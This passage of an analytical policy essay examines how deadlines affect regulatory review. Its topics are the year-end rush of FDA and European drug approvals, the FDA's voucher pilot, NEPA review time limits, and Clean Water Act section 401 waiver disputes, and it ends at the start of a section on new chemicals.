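The American and European estimates are similar, but the European one is more precise. The American coefficient of 0.207, with a standard error of 0.106, corresponds to 23% more reports, with a confidence interval from 0% to 51%. The European coefficient of 0.168, with a standard error of 0.057, corresponds to 18% more, with an interval from 6% to 32%. Both intervals use the same formula as the one for the FDA's deadline drugs.

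A safe but popular drug can have more reports than a dangerous one that few people use. When Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of US prescriptions, the gap did not shrink. After that adjustment, drugs approved in December had about 41% more reports overall and 24% more reports of deaths.

The gap was also wider in years when December had a larger share of the approvals. When that share was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports. This fits the idea that overworked reviewers miss things, although the researchers could not see how many applications were waiting.

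The FDA has no reason to hurry before Lunar New Year, so the drugs it approved in the preceding week should look like other drugs. Their total reports did, but they had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference. The likely reason is that the study treats each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate observation, which turns at most 3,312 American drugs into 9,389 observations. The standard errors account for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but not for the same drug appearing several times. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider than the published ones, especially for results that rest on a single week of approvals each year.

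### Difficult drugs and clever filing

Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year, which would bring back the selection effect. Cohen and colleagues checked this by comparing how novel the drugs were. They counted a drug as novel if its molecule was unlike earlier ones, or if it was the first to act on a particular target in the body. December drugs were no more novel than others on either measure, and they had not spent unusually long in review. These checks are better than those in most studies of deadlines, but novelty is only a rough measure of a reviewer's doubts about a particular trial.

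Companies might also time their applications to catch regulators at their busiest. A company that wanted a December decision from the FDA would file in February for a standard review or June for a priority one. The researchers checked the filing dates of 1,890 American applications and found no surge in those months. Drugs due for a decision in December had, if anything, slightly fewer reports of side effects than others.

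That last result rules out strategically timed filing, but it also poses a problem for the argument that rushed reviews cause harm. Many drugs due in December presumably receive their decision in December, so they should share some of that harm. If they don't, the extra reports must come mostly from drugs due in other months but decided in December, some of which had probably missed their deadlines because of problems. The estimate is too imprecise to settle the point, with an interval from about 32% fewer reports to 19% more.

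Even so, the study is the best evidence that time pressure affects reviews when no statute imposes it, so a legislature that abolished a review deadline would remove only one source of haste. The surge in approvals is large and appears under several legal systems, but the harm to patients is less certain.

### From reports to lives

Cohen and colleagues also estimated how many people die because of the year-end rush. American and European regulators approve an average of 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time collects about 1,200 reports of side effects. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death. The calculation is then

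77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

Other assumptions raise the total to as many as 9,000. At $885,000 per life, a low figure from a US government compensation program, the loss is between $1.2 billion and $8 billion a year.

The estimate assumes that regulators would have approved all the December drugs anyway, but with better instructions on doses and dangerous combinations. That is cautious, because a careful reviewer might have refused some of them. The estimate also counts only deaths, not other harms. But a report identifies a suspected drug without proving that it caused the death. The 20% is uncertain too, and replacing it with the ends of the American interval gives anywhere from roughly zero to 3,600 deaths.

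The researchers do not conclude that the rush is bad on balance, because they could count reports of harm but not the patients whom the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushing approvals in December brings them closer to the right standard, and the extra side effects are worth accepting. But a regulator that is too strict should relax its standard all year, since it is hard to think of a reason to lower it only in December.

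### Smoothing approvals and checking twice

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies, which they describe as simple and fairly cheap. The first is to limit how many drugs a regulator may approve in one month, for example to twice the average of the previous 11 months. This limit would do little in the United States, where December approvals average 1.95 times the average for other months. Elsewhere the ratio is 2.9, so the limit would hold back many drugs. A regulator could respond by approving them in November instead, and the limit would also keep some drugs that were ready off the market.

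The second remedy is a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before the end of a month, the end of a year or a long holiday. These drugs would not go on sale until reviewers had looked at them again after the date had passed, in early January for instance. This addresses the suspected cause, because reviewers would have no date to beat the second time. Covering every month-end would be a lot of work, since about 42% of American approvals fall in the last third of a month. The remedy makes more sense for December alone, when delaying each drug by a few weeks would give reviewers time to recheck the label.

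### A promise of one to two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a pilot program that put drug reviews under far greater time pressure. Selected drugs would receive a "national priority voucher", which promised a decision within one to two months. The usual time is 10 to 12 months, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States and making treatment cheaper.

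No law set this time limit. An FDA fact sheet calls the review times flexible targets and allows reviewers to ask for extensions, and the agency faces no penalty for being late. The pilot is therefore a test of pressure from agency leaders, not of a statutory deadline.

The one-to-two-month count also began only after companies had submitted part of their application. They had to send their manufacturing data and proposed label at least 60 days before the rest, which gave reviewers a head start on the label, the part that tends to suffer at the end of a normal review. At the end, reviewers presented their recommendation to a panel of senior officials at a one-day meeting modelled on the conferences where hospital doctors discuss cancer patients.

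The FDA first planned to choose no more than five drugs. It awarded nine vouchers in October 2025 and had awarded 18 by the end of the year and at least 22 by June 2026. The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that staff received written procedures only in January, three months after the first awards. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026 and that several reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

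### Late decisions and missing data

The FDA began missing its target almost immediately. In January 2026 Reuters reported from internal documents that the agency had delayed four of the first seven or so reviews. Reviewers had planned to decide by 21 November on a wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, but put off the decision by more than a month after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death that they considered related to treatment. They also took two more weeks to review bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, because they doubted one of the trial's measures of success and wanted to know whether patients might abuse the drug. The documents also showed delays for a lung cancer drug and Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill.

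Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays "a very good sign" because they meant the agency was willing to stop and ask questions. She seems right, since a reviewer who can miss a target without penalty has much less reason to approve a doubtful drug. This may be why the shortest time limit in the FDA's history did not lead to automatic approval of these applications.

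Perrone (2026) gives a less reassuring account in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, based on interviews with seven current and recently departed employees. Lilly wanted FDA staff to cut the usual 60-day completeness check on its weight-loss pill to one week, and the two sides settled on two weeks. Some data on the pill's chemistry appeared to be missing. When reviewers raised this, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA has since approved the pill.

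The employees also said that senior officials, rather than the reviewers, voted on voucher drugs, but the FDA says the decision stayed with the usual centre. The head of the drug centre, and then the agency's principal deputy commissioner, declined to sign the approvals because they doubted that the arrangement was legal.

Haste and political control could lead to wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. In June 2026 Michael Davis, the acting head of the drug centre, wrote a memo about a drug that his predecessor had blocked by repeatedly overruling career staff. According to BioCentury (2026), the memo also describes how the voucher process let political appointees overrule reviewers without recording their evidence. This is a problem with authority more than with time, so the pilot is a poor test of speed alone. If a voucher drug goes wrong, critics will be able to blame the speed of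 the review or the political control.

### The argument over speed

Peter Stein ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 until the agency dismissed him in the layoffs of April 2025. At an industry meeting in June 2026, he called the two-month timeline "almost like an insult to the FDA reviewers". He argued that companies spend 7 to 12 years developing a drug, so a review of several months adds only modestly to the total (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). He said a two-month review creates conflict between reviewers who want the right answer and a commissioner who wants a fast one, and leaves the decision to senior people who may know little about drug development.

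Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in late 2025, made a related criticism. According to Bloomberg Law, he thought the FDA should look for review steps it could speed up instead of promising approval in a set number of months.

Supporters answer that much of the usual wait is unrelated to careful reading. Kate Rawson, an editor at the research firm Prevision Policy, said at the same meeting as Stein that the program removed the "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. She expected the pilot to end up much like an existing FDA program for cancer drugs, which also accepts data as they arrive. If she is right, the FDA can save several months without reviewers having to read faster. Stein praised the cancer program but doubted it would suit every kind of drug.

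The benefit to patients varies greatly from drug to drug. One voucher went to a pair of Johnson & Johnson medicines for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. A few months can decide whether those patients live to receive the treatment. Speed matters much less for another approval, a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug already on sale. The White House had paired vouchers with price cuts by the makers of obesity drugs, so medical urgency was not the only reason for choosing a drug.

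### Fewer people to do the work

The pilot began while the FDA was losing staff faster than it ever had. In the year to September 2025, the drug centre's workforce fell 18%, from 6,044 to 4,951, as 1,219 people left and 126 joined. The centre for biologics, which covers vaccines and gene therapies, shrank from 1,373 to 1,149. Both centres lost more people in the last three months of 2025, according to the FDA's quarterly hiring tables.

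Steven Grossman, a consultant who follows the agency, calculated that the remaining employees would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work. He doubted that this was possible and thought it would take years if it was (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). So far the effect on speed has been smaller than such figures suggest. Drug reviews held steady in 2025, although The FDA Group, a consultancy, warned that the agency had little spare capacity left (*FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*). Many drugs that received a decision in 2025 had also been reviewed partly by the old workforce. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

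A one-month review needs several specialists at once, and a smaller agency has to take them from other applications. Other patients may then wait longer for other drugs, which would offset part of the eight months that a voucher drug gains.

### Shelved, or merely under review

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the agency's leaders had told companies they could still apply but their applications would not advance, and that the panel of senior officials no longer met. Career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program, including two psilocybin treatments for depression. A health department spokeswoman said that the pilot was continuing and that the FDA was using comments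 from a June public hearing to refine it.

Both versions could be true for a while, since a program can officially continue without new entrants. Its future depends on the next commissioner, who has not been chosen. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, on 18 November, and the next nominee will probably need approval from a Democratic-controlled Congress, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026).

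The safety record of the voucher drugs will take years to appear, and even then it may not be very informative. In the FDA staff's study of 219 earlier drugs, about 14% received a late black-box warning, after at least six years on the market. At that rate, 12 approvals would produce one or two warnings. If the short reviews doubled the risk, we would expect about three, but the chance of two or fewer would still be roughly one in three. Several of the 12 were also new uses or versions of familiar medicines, and FDA staff told Perrone they had picked some of the early drugs because they would be quick to review. A clean record for these drugs would therefore be weak evidence that a one-month review is safe for a difficult drug.

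## Time limits on US environmental reviews

The FDA's one-to-two-month reviews were an experiment by agency leaders, and their targets were not legally binding. Congress set time limits on environmental reviews by law in 2023, and in 2025 it offered shorter ones to applicants who pay a fee. The Interior Department has cut some reviews of energy projects even further, to two or four weeks.

These time limits are decision deadlines, because the agency must finish the review before it approves the project. But the quality of an environmental review is harder to judge than that of a drug approval. A drug side effect that reviewers miss may later lead to a black-box warning, whereas if they miss a mine's effect on groundwater, people may never connect the damage to the review.

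### A short assessment or a full statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It covers what agencies build or fund and what they permit, such as a private mine on federal land. The Act regulates only the procedure, so an agency that has properly described the damage an action would do may still go ahead with it.

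The depth of the study depends on the likely harm. Most actions fall under a *categorical exclusion*, a class of routine activity that the agency has already judged harmless. If the agency is unsure, it writes an *environmental assessment*, a shorter study that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study the project fully.

The full study is an *environmental impact statement*. The agency publishes a notice of intent, asks the public what to examine, and drafts a comparison of the project with its alternatives, including doing nothing. It takes comments on the draft, publishes a final statement, and then issues its decision separately. About 99% of reviews are exclusions or assessments, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. The political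 argument about delay mostly concerns the other 1%, which includes the largest projects.

### The limits and who can enforce them

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an environmental impact statement. It also capped assessments at 75 pages and impact statements at 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Citations and appendices do not count toward the page limits, so an agency can comply by moving material into appendices.

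The time limit starts when the agency decides that it must do the review, tells the applicant that the application is complete, or publishes its notice of intent, whichever comes first. The agency controls all three events, so it can do months of work before the time limit starts.

An agency that is running late can extend its deadline after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also required the agency to extend it in writing. The Council withdrew that rule in 2025 along with the rest of its NEPA regulations, but the limits and the power to extend them remain in the statute. The same section requires agencies that share a project to choose one to lead the review and set a schedule, according to PolicyRisk's *Timely and Unified Federal Reviews* (updated April 2026).

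If the agency neither finishes the review on time nor extends the deadline, only the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new date, normally within 90 days. A neighbour who thinks the agency is rushing has to wait and challenge the final document. The agency must also explain its missed deadlines to Congress every year. A missed deadline never counts as approval, though it does under some other environmental laws.

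Courts do enforce similar review deadlines. In August 2026 an Oregon federal judge halted a Defense Department freeze on wind projects, finding that the department had probably missed its deadlines for checking whether the projects would affect military readiness (Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*). The case did not involve NEPA, but it shows how a deadline can work against an agency that delays deliberately.

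In July 2025 Congress added a paid fast track. A sponsor who pays 125% of the expected cost of the review gets an environmental assessment within 180 days or an environmental impact statement within a year. The law does not direct the money to the agency doing the work, so unlike the FDA's fees, it may not pay for more staff. Sponsors may also write the review themselves under the agency's supervision, which is faster, but they have the strongest motive to play down the harm.

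The Interior Department introduced its emergency procedures in April 2025, after President Trump declared a national energy emergency.

| Limit | Assessment | Impact statement | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statute | 1 year | 2 years | Earliest of three agency actions |
| 2025 paid track | 180 days | 1 year | Payment for an assessment, notice of intent for a statement |
| Interior emergency procedures | About 14 days | About 28 days | Complete application for an assessment, notice of intent for a statement |

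Sponsors must request the emergency procedures in writing, according to Mondaq's *Interior fast tracks statutory reviews of energy and mining projects*. Eligible projects include those involving oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power. The Department of the Interior (2025) says that projects still need other permits, such as those required by the clean air and water laws, and that the 28-day limit applies where it is the only federal agency involved. The procedures depend on the declared emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it each year.

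### Reviews were already getting shorter

The Council on Environmental Quality measured the time from notice of intent to final statement for 1,903 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The typical statement took 3.2 years in 2010–2018. The figures for later years are:

| Year finished | Finished within two years | Median time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
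| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

The median time to complete an environmental impact statement fell by 1.4 years between 2019 and 2024, but 0.8 years of that drop came before 2023. The share of statements finished within two years was the same in 2024 as in 2022. The 2023 Act therefore cannot have caused most of the improvement.

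The Act can't explain much of the later improvement either. Of the statements finished in 2024, 59% had taken more than two years, so they must have begun before Congress set the limits in June 2023. The deadline may have hurried some of these along, but nobody has measured that. Any statement that began under the Act and was finished by the end of 2024 took less than 19 months, because slower ones were still unfinished. Counting only finished reviews therefore makes reviews under a recent reform look faster than they are.

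The Council suggests using *survival analysis*, which takes all the reviews that began in a given year and tracks the share still unfinished after each month. It says this will require several more years of data. Even then, the comparison will be hard to interpret, because the Council's own regulations had already set a two-year limit in September 2020. As with the FDA, the government also increased spending on staff at about the same time as the deadline.

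The two-year limit also covers only part of the wait, because it ends with the final statement. Agencies then took a median of 2.8 months, and an average of 5.3 months, to issue a decision, although the rules required them to wait only 30 days.

### What holds reviews up

The most detailed evidence on delay comes from the Forest Service, which writes more impact statements than any other agency. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022), analysed 41,194 of its decisions from 2004 to 2020. The median time was 112 days for an exclusion, 445 for an assessment and 1,007 for an impact statement. More than half of the assessments and more than half of the statements would have missed the 2023 limits, even though the agency finishes its statements faster than most.

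The type of review explained only 20% of the variation in how long reviews took, which suggests that depth of analysis did not cause most of the delay. Adding the year, the region and 43 kinds of activity, such as logging or trail work, raised the share explained to 25%. About 16% of assessments took longer than the median impact statement, and 11% of exclusions took longer than the median assessment, even though an exclusion involves very little analysis.

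Ruple and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to causes outside the Act. For years the Forest Service paid for firefighting with money from its other programs, and its staff outside firefighting fell from 18,000 in 1995 to 11,000 in 2015. In one of their examples, a botanist goes to a fire for a few weeks and misses the flowering season of a rare plant, which delays the survey by a year. Applicants can also cause delays, as when an oil company changes the number or spacing of its wells halfway through a review and the agency has to study the new plan. Some projects also wait for permits under other laws. In a survey about delays, three agencies blamed factors outside the NEPA process 68% to 84% of the time.

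Agencies have a reason to blame outsiders, and the Forest Service helped pay for the study of its own decisions. The unexplained 75% does not prove outside causes either, because the model does not measure how much opposition a project faced or how many alternatives the staff compared, and both affect the work that the Act requires. But that work is hard to blame for the slow exclusions, which require so little writing. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the Act, also concludes that environmental reviews are seldom the main reason a project is late.

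One major cause of delay does lie in the analysis itself. Forest Service employees described "bulletproofing" their documents, which means adding pages in case of a lawsuit. Opponents sue over only about 0.2% of all NEPA decisions and 0.6% of the Forest Service's. Bulletproofing may partly explain these low rates, and the rates would be higher for big, contested projects alone. Still, an agency that prepares every document for a lawsuit spends a lot of time preparing for lawsuits that are never filed.

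Doing more analysis up front sometimes speeds up later approvals. Most federal offices that approve oil and gas drilling took between 106 and 220 days per permit, while the office in Pinedale, Wyoming, took 49. It had already written a full impact statement for each of its oil and gas fields, so it could refer to those statements when approving individual wells.

### Do faster reviews turn out worse?

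There are few direct measures of a review's quality, so researchers often look at lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reported that opponents were 1.4 times as likely to sue agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, as to sue others. It also found that agencies that spent longer on their documents tended to do better in court. Two studies that Ruple and colleagues cite found that impact statements were more likely to be challenged when agencies spent less time on them.

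Ruple and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Forest Service's higher rate of litigation comes from its fast reviews or something else. The type of project could explain it, because the agency approves logging, which attracts lawsuits however long the review takes.

The time lost to redoing work is easier to estimate. Research on statements from 1998 to 2006 found that agencies needed about 27 more months when they had to supplement a statement. Suppose a deadline saves six months on every statement but makes some of them inadequate. The saving disappears if the chance of needing a supplement rises by 6/27, or about 22 percentage points. A modest deadline probably doesn't raise the chance that much, but a severe one might. The calculation covers only time, not any harm from gaps that nobody notices.

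A better test would be whether the review changed the project. An earlier study by Ruple and a colleague compared draft and final statements for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. Environmental impact fell more when the statement considered more than four alternatives than when it considered three or fewer. Larger projects may have more room for improvement, so the extra alternatives might not be the cause. But each alternative takes time and pages to study, so an agency short of both has a reason to consider fewer.

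### Seven County and the meaning of a reversal

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made lawsuits a much weaker measure of the quality of environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court had thrown out the board's approval because the board had not properly studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

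The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in his opinion, which is excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what a statement covers and in how much detail, and the agency need not study the effects of separate projects. The three liberal justices agreed with the result but did not join the opinion. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that even if a court finds a violation, it need not cancel the approval while the agency repairs its analysis.

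After this ruling, the reversal rate could fall even as reviews get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents challenge 100 statements, 30 have serious gaps, and judges strike down 20 of those 30. Under the new standard, the same judges would strike down only 8. If tight deadlines raised the number with serious gaps to 45, judges would strike down 12 at the new rate. The reversal rate would have fallen from 20% to 12% while the number of statements with serious gaps rose by half.

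Some omissions also no longer count as errors. Before 2025, the railway board could lose a case for leaving drilling out of its review. Now it can't, although the oil would affect the air just as much.

The ruling also makes it harder to tell how much deadlines speed up reviews. If agencies believe that judges will defer to them, they have less reason to protect their statements against lawsuits, and the statements should get shorter and quicker even without a deadline. Agencies have already started to adjust. The federal energy regulator dropped or changed one of its environmental analysis requirements, citing both the ruling and earlier regulatory changes, according to Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*. Another case, argued in October 2026, concerns whether an agency must do any environmental review when it renews a hazardous-waste permit. Schiff and Yates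 argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a Cato Institute essay, that the decision ended the modern era of environmental law as far as NEPA is concerned.

### Padding or investigation?

The railway case is also the best argument for page caps and deadlines. Very few people can read 3,600 pages, and the board still lost in the appeals court. If staff write partly to deter lawsuits, a cap gives them an excuse to stop, and a deadline makes them decide early which effects matter. The R Street Institute's figures suggest that statements could be shorter. The median length fell from 490 pages in 2016 to about 312 in 2019, well before Congress imposed a cap.

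Delay can harm the environment too. In 2002 the Forest Service moved $1.2 million from a project in Montana to firefighting. The project would have stabilised nine miles of collapsing road that was washing sediment into a stream with a threatened fish species. Two years later the agency had enough money to stabilise only two miles, and more sediment had built up. Budget decisions caused this delay, but a slow review would have had the same effect.

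Ruple and colleagues argue that the deadlines and page limits in the 2020 NEPA regulations treat a symptom. They compare a page limit on a disclosure document to one on a telephone book, since the only way to meet it is to leave something out. An agency might also split a project into pieces small enough to fit the limits, which is illegal but can be hard to detect. A deadline for the NEPA review doesn't apply to a project's other reviews. A logging road across a wetland may need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and advice from the wildlife service, and neither agency has to meet the NEPA deadline.

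The telephone-book comparison goes too far, because an impact statement is meant to analyze as well as disclose, and good analysis leaves things out. The objection that deadlines treat a symptom is stronger, because a deadline does not give an agency more specialists, such as botanists.

The two-year limit probably does little damage. The agency can extend the deadline if it needs more time, and a late agency normally faces nothing worse than a court order setting a new date. This weak penalty is close to the mild bonus in Carpenter and Grimmer's model, which hardly changed the rate of wrong approvals. It is also a reason to doubt that the limit speeds up reviews much.

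### Reviews in two or four weeks

In an emergency, Interior now allows 28 days for an impact statement and 14 for an assessment, far less than even quick reviews took before. At the Forest Service, the fastest 5% of impact statements took up to 294 days, and the fastest 5% of assessments took up to 91.

Some of the time saved comes from moving work out of the measured period, as the FDA did with its vouchers. A company can finish its surveys before it applies, and Interior can prepare a draft before it publishes the notice of intent. That may be reasonable for a mine with good data. But if nobody has surveyed the site in the right season, and the plants don't flower during the 14-day review, the reviewers must rely on old data or on the company's.

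The public loses most of its time to respond. Agencies normally allow 45 days for comments on a draft impact statement, while Interior's plan allowed about 10, according to E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*. That would leave 18 days for all other work, including reading the comments. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* adds that the department can choose whether to take comments on a statement and takes none on assessments. Local people often know about a spring or a migration route that is missing from the agency's maps, so losing their comments can make reviews less accurate as well as less fair. Skipping comments could also hurt the department in court. Opponents generally can't sue over an issue that they failed to raise during the comment period, but the department loses that protection if there was no comment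 period.

The clearest warning so far about shortcuts comes from a project outside the energy list. In September 2026 an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval of the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada. Officials had relied on a review they had completed for a solar power plant, and the board said environmental groups were likely to prove a violation of the Act (Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*). The suspension is not a final ruling, and officials had reused an old review rather than rushed a new one. But a deadline of 14 or 28 days gives officials a strong reason to reuse old reviews.

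## When a missed deadline means approval: water certifications and new chemicals

If a federal agency misses the deadline for an environmental review, the project waits. Other laws treat a missed deadline as approval. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state that takes more than a year to rule on a dam or a pipeline loses its authority over the project's effects on the state's water. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA had not acted within 90 days. Congress then kept the 90-day deadline but barred companies from starting production until the EPA had acted. This change allows a before-and-after comparison of the two rules, which few other deadlines offer.

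### One year to answer

Many projects that discharge into rivers or wetlands need federal permission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses most privately owned hydroelectric dams, for example, and the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill wetlands. Section 401 bars these agencies from approving a project until the state where the discharge begins has certified that it will meet water quality standards. Some Native American tribes have the same power.

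A state can certify the project, certify it with conditions or refuse. A refusal blocks the federal license, and any conditions become binding terms of the license. Refusals are rare, so most of a state's influence comes from the conditions. States and tribes signed off on 95% of the permits that the Army Corps approved, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states' authority to block pipeline construction* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

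The state must act "within a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)" after it receives the request. If it doesn't, it waives its authority. The federal agency can then license the project without the state's certification and treat the conditions the state wanted as recommendations. If the state and the federal agency can't agree on a period, EPA rules set the limit at six months.

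Waiver is milder than approval, since FERC must still decide whether to license the dam. But it leaves the regulator whose job is to enforce the state's water standards without a say in that decision.

### The same letter every year

For years, states and applicants worked together to avoid the one-year limit. Shortly before the year ran out, the applicant would withdraw its request and resubmit it, and everyone treated this as starting a new one-year period. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined an extreme example in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019).

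The case concerned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Their license dated from 1954 and expired in 2006, and that year their owner, PacifiCorp, asked both states for certification. In 2010 the company, the two states and a group of tribes, farmers and conservationists signed a settlement that aimed to decommission the lower dams by 2020. PacifiCorp promised that until then it would withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to prevent a waiver. Each year it did both in a one-page letter. More than a decade after the first request, neither state had decided.

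The arrangement suited those who had signed it. The states kept their authority without having to use it, and PacifiCorp kept running the dams on annual licenses that kept the 1954 terms, which presumably included far fewer environmental conditions than a new license would. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, had not signed the agreement.

In 2012 the tribe asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused, reasoning that each resubmission was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The court held instead that PacifiCorp had never meant to file a new request and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. FERC had told the court that such delays were now common. Of the 43 license applications before it, 27 were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

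The remedy was odd for a tribe that lived below the dams. It ended the delay but also took away both states' power to impose water conditions on dams that did not meet modern environmental standards. When a regulator's silence counts as waiver, the people it is supposed to protect bear part of the penalty for its delay.

The decision ended written agreements of this kind, but applicants could still withdraw requests. The judges declined to say what would happen if an applicant withdrew its request and submitted a wholly new one, or how different the new request would have to be. FERC at first read the ruling broadly. In one case it found a waiver after emails showed that state staff had prompted an applicant to withdraw and resubmit just before the deadline. In another it decided that California had coordinated years of resubmissions with the Nevada Irrigation District, which runs hydroelectric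 projects in the state. The Ninth Circuit threw out FERC's findings of waiver against California in *Cal. State Water Res. Control Bd. v. FERC* (2022), and the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected the district's last attempt to revive its case. The judges viewed California's letters confirming each new date as routine replies that did not prove an agreement. The law firm Troutman noted after that ruling that no court since *Hoopa Valley* had found enough evidence of a coordinated scheme.

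### Refusing an incomplete file

A state that lacks information near the end of the year can avoid this argument by refusing certification. California did this with two irrigation districts that own dams on the Tuolumne River, which led to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022).

The districts asked for certification in January 2018. The state water board refused 363 days later, "without prejudice", so they could apply again. They resubmitted essentially the same requests, which the board refused after 364 days. This is bunching, but of refusals just before the deadline. The board explained that FERC had not finished its environmental review and that the districts had not started the one California law required before the board could certify the projects. In January 2021, after a change in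 that law, the board certified both projects and attached about 45 conditions.

The districts wanted the conditions removed. They argued that a refusal that doesn't judge the merits is not an action, so the state had waived its authority years before. If such refusals counted, they said, a state could avoid the one-year limit by refusing one request after another indefinitely. FERC replied that applicants could abuse the districts' rule by filing a request with little information and waiting. The state would then have to certify a project it could not assess or lose its authority over the project.

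The court sided with FERC and the state, but FERC commissioner James Danly did not. In his dissent, *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, he called repeated refusals essentially the same as the Klamath scheme. FERC's majority had left open the possibility that courts might one day agree with him.

Danly is right that an applicant can wait just as long under either practice, but a refusal forces the state to give its reasons, and the applicant can then fix the problem or challenge the decision. The Tuolumne districts could have started the missing review at any time, whereas PacifiCorp's request had been complete for more than a decade.

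A refusal is harder to defend when someone other than the applicant must supply the missing information. In October 2022 Maine refused to certify a hydroelectric project owned by Brookfield, a power company. According to the opinion in *Brookfield White Pine Hydro LLC v. FERC*, the state said it needed, among other things, a federal fisheries agency's opinion on Atlantic salmon and a supplemental impact statement that FERC was still preparing. A federal agency has two years to write an impact statement, but a state has at most one year to act on a certification request. A state that relies on the federal study can therefore run out of time before the study is finished.

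### EPA closes one route and leaves the other

EPA (2026) announced a final rule on 2 December that forbids states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. The rule also limits the state's review to whether a project's discharges will meet water quality requirements, and lets a state change a certification only if the applicant agrees. The 2023 rules it replaces had let states consider the licensed activity's effects on water, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said some states had "weaponized" certification to stop projects for reasons unrelated to water. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

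The rule also changes what starts the clock. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2018 that the year starts when the state receives a request, not when it considers the file complete, because otherwise the state could keep asking for information indefinitely. But the 2023 rules let each state add to what a request must contain, and companies complained that they could not tell when the clock had started. The new rule sets one list for the whole country. The list in EPA's January proposal, *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), included the federal application, a description and map of the discharges, and any water quality material that the applicant had readily available.

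EPA acknowledged in the proposal that this list is enough to start the review period but may not be enough for a decision. The state can ask for more information during that period. If the applicant doesn't supply it, the state can refuse certification and cite the missing information as the reason.

States will therefore probably refuse more often. Under the old practice, a state that needed two more months to get a fish study could suggest that the applicant refile. Now it must either decide without the study or refuse. Critics may take the increase in refusals as more evidence of obstruction, even if the states are no stricter than before.

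California's water regulators opposed the proposal, and environmental groups and Democratic-led states are likely to sue. EPA has rewritten these rules three times since 2020, so the latest version may not last either.

### Ninety days for a new chemical

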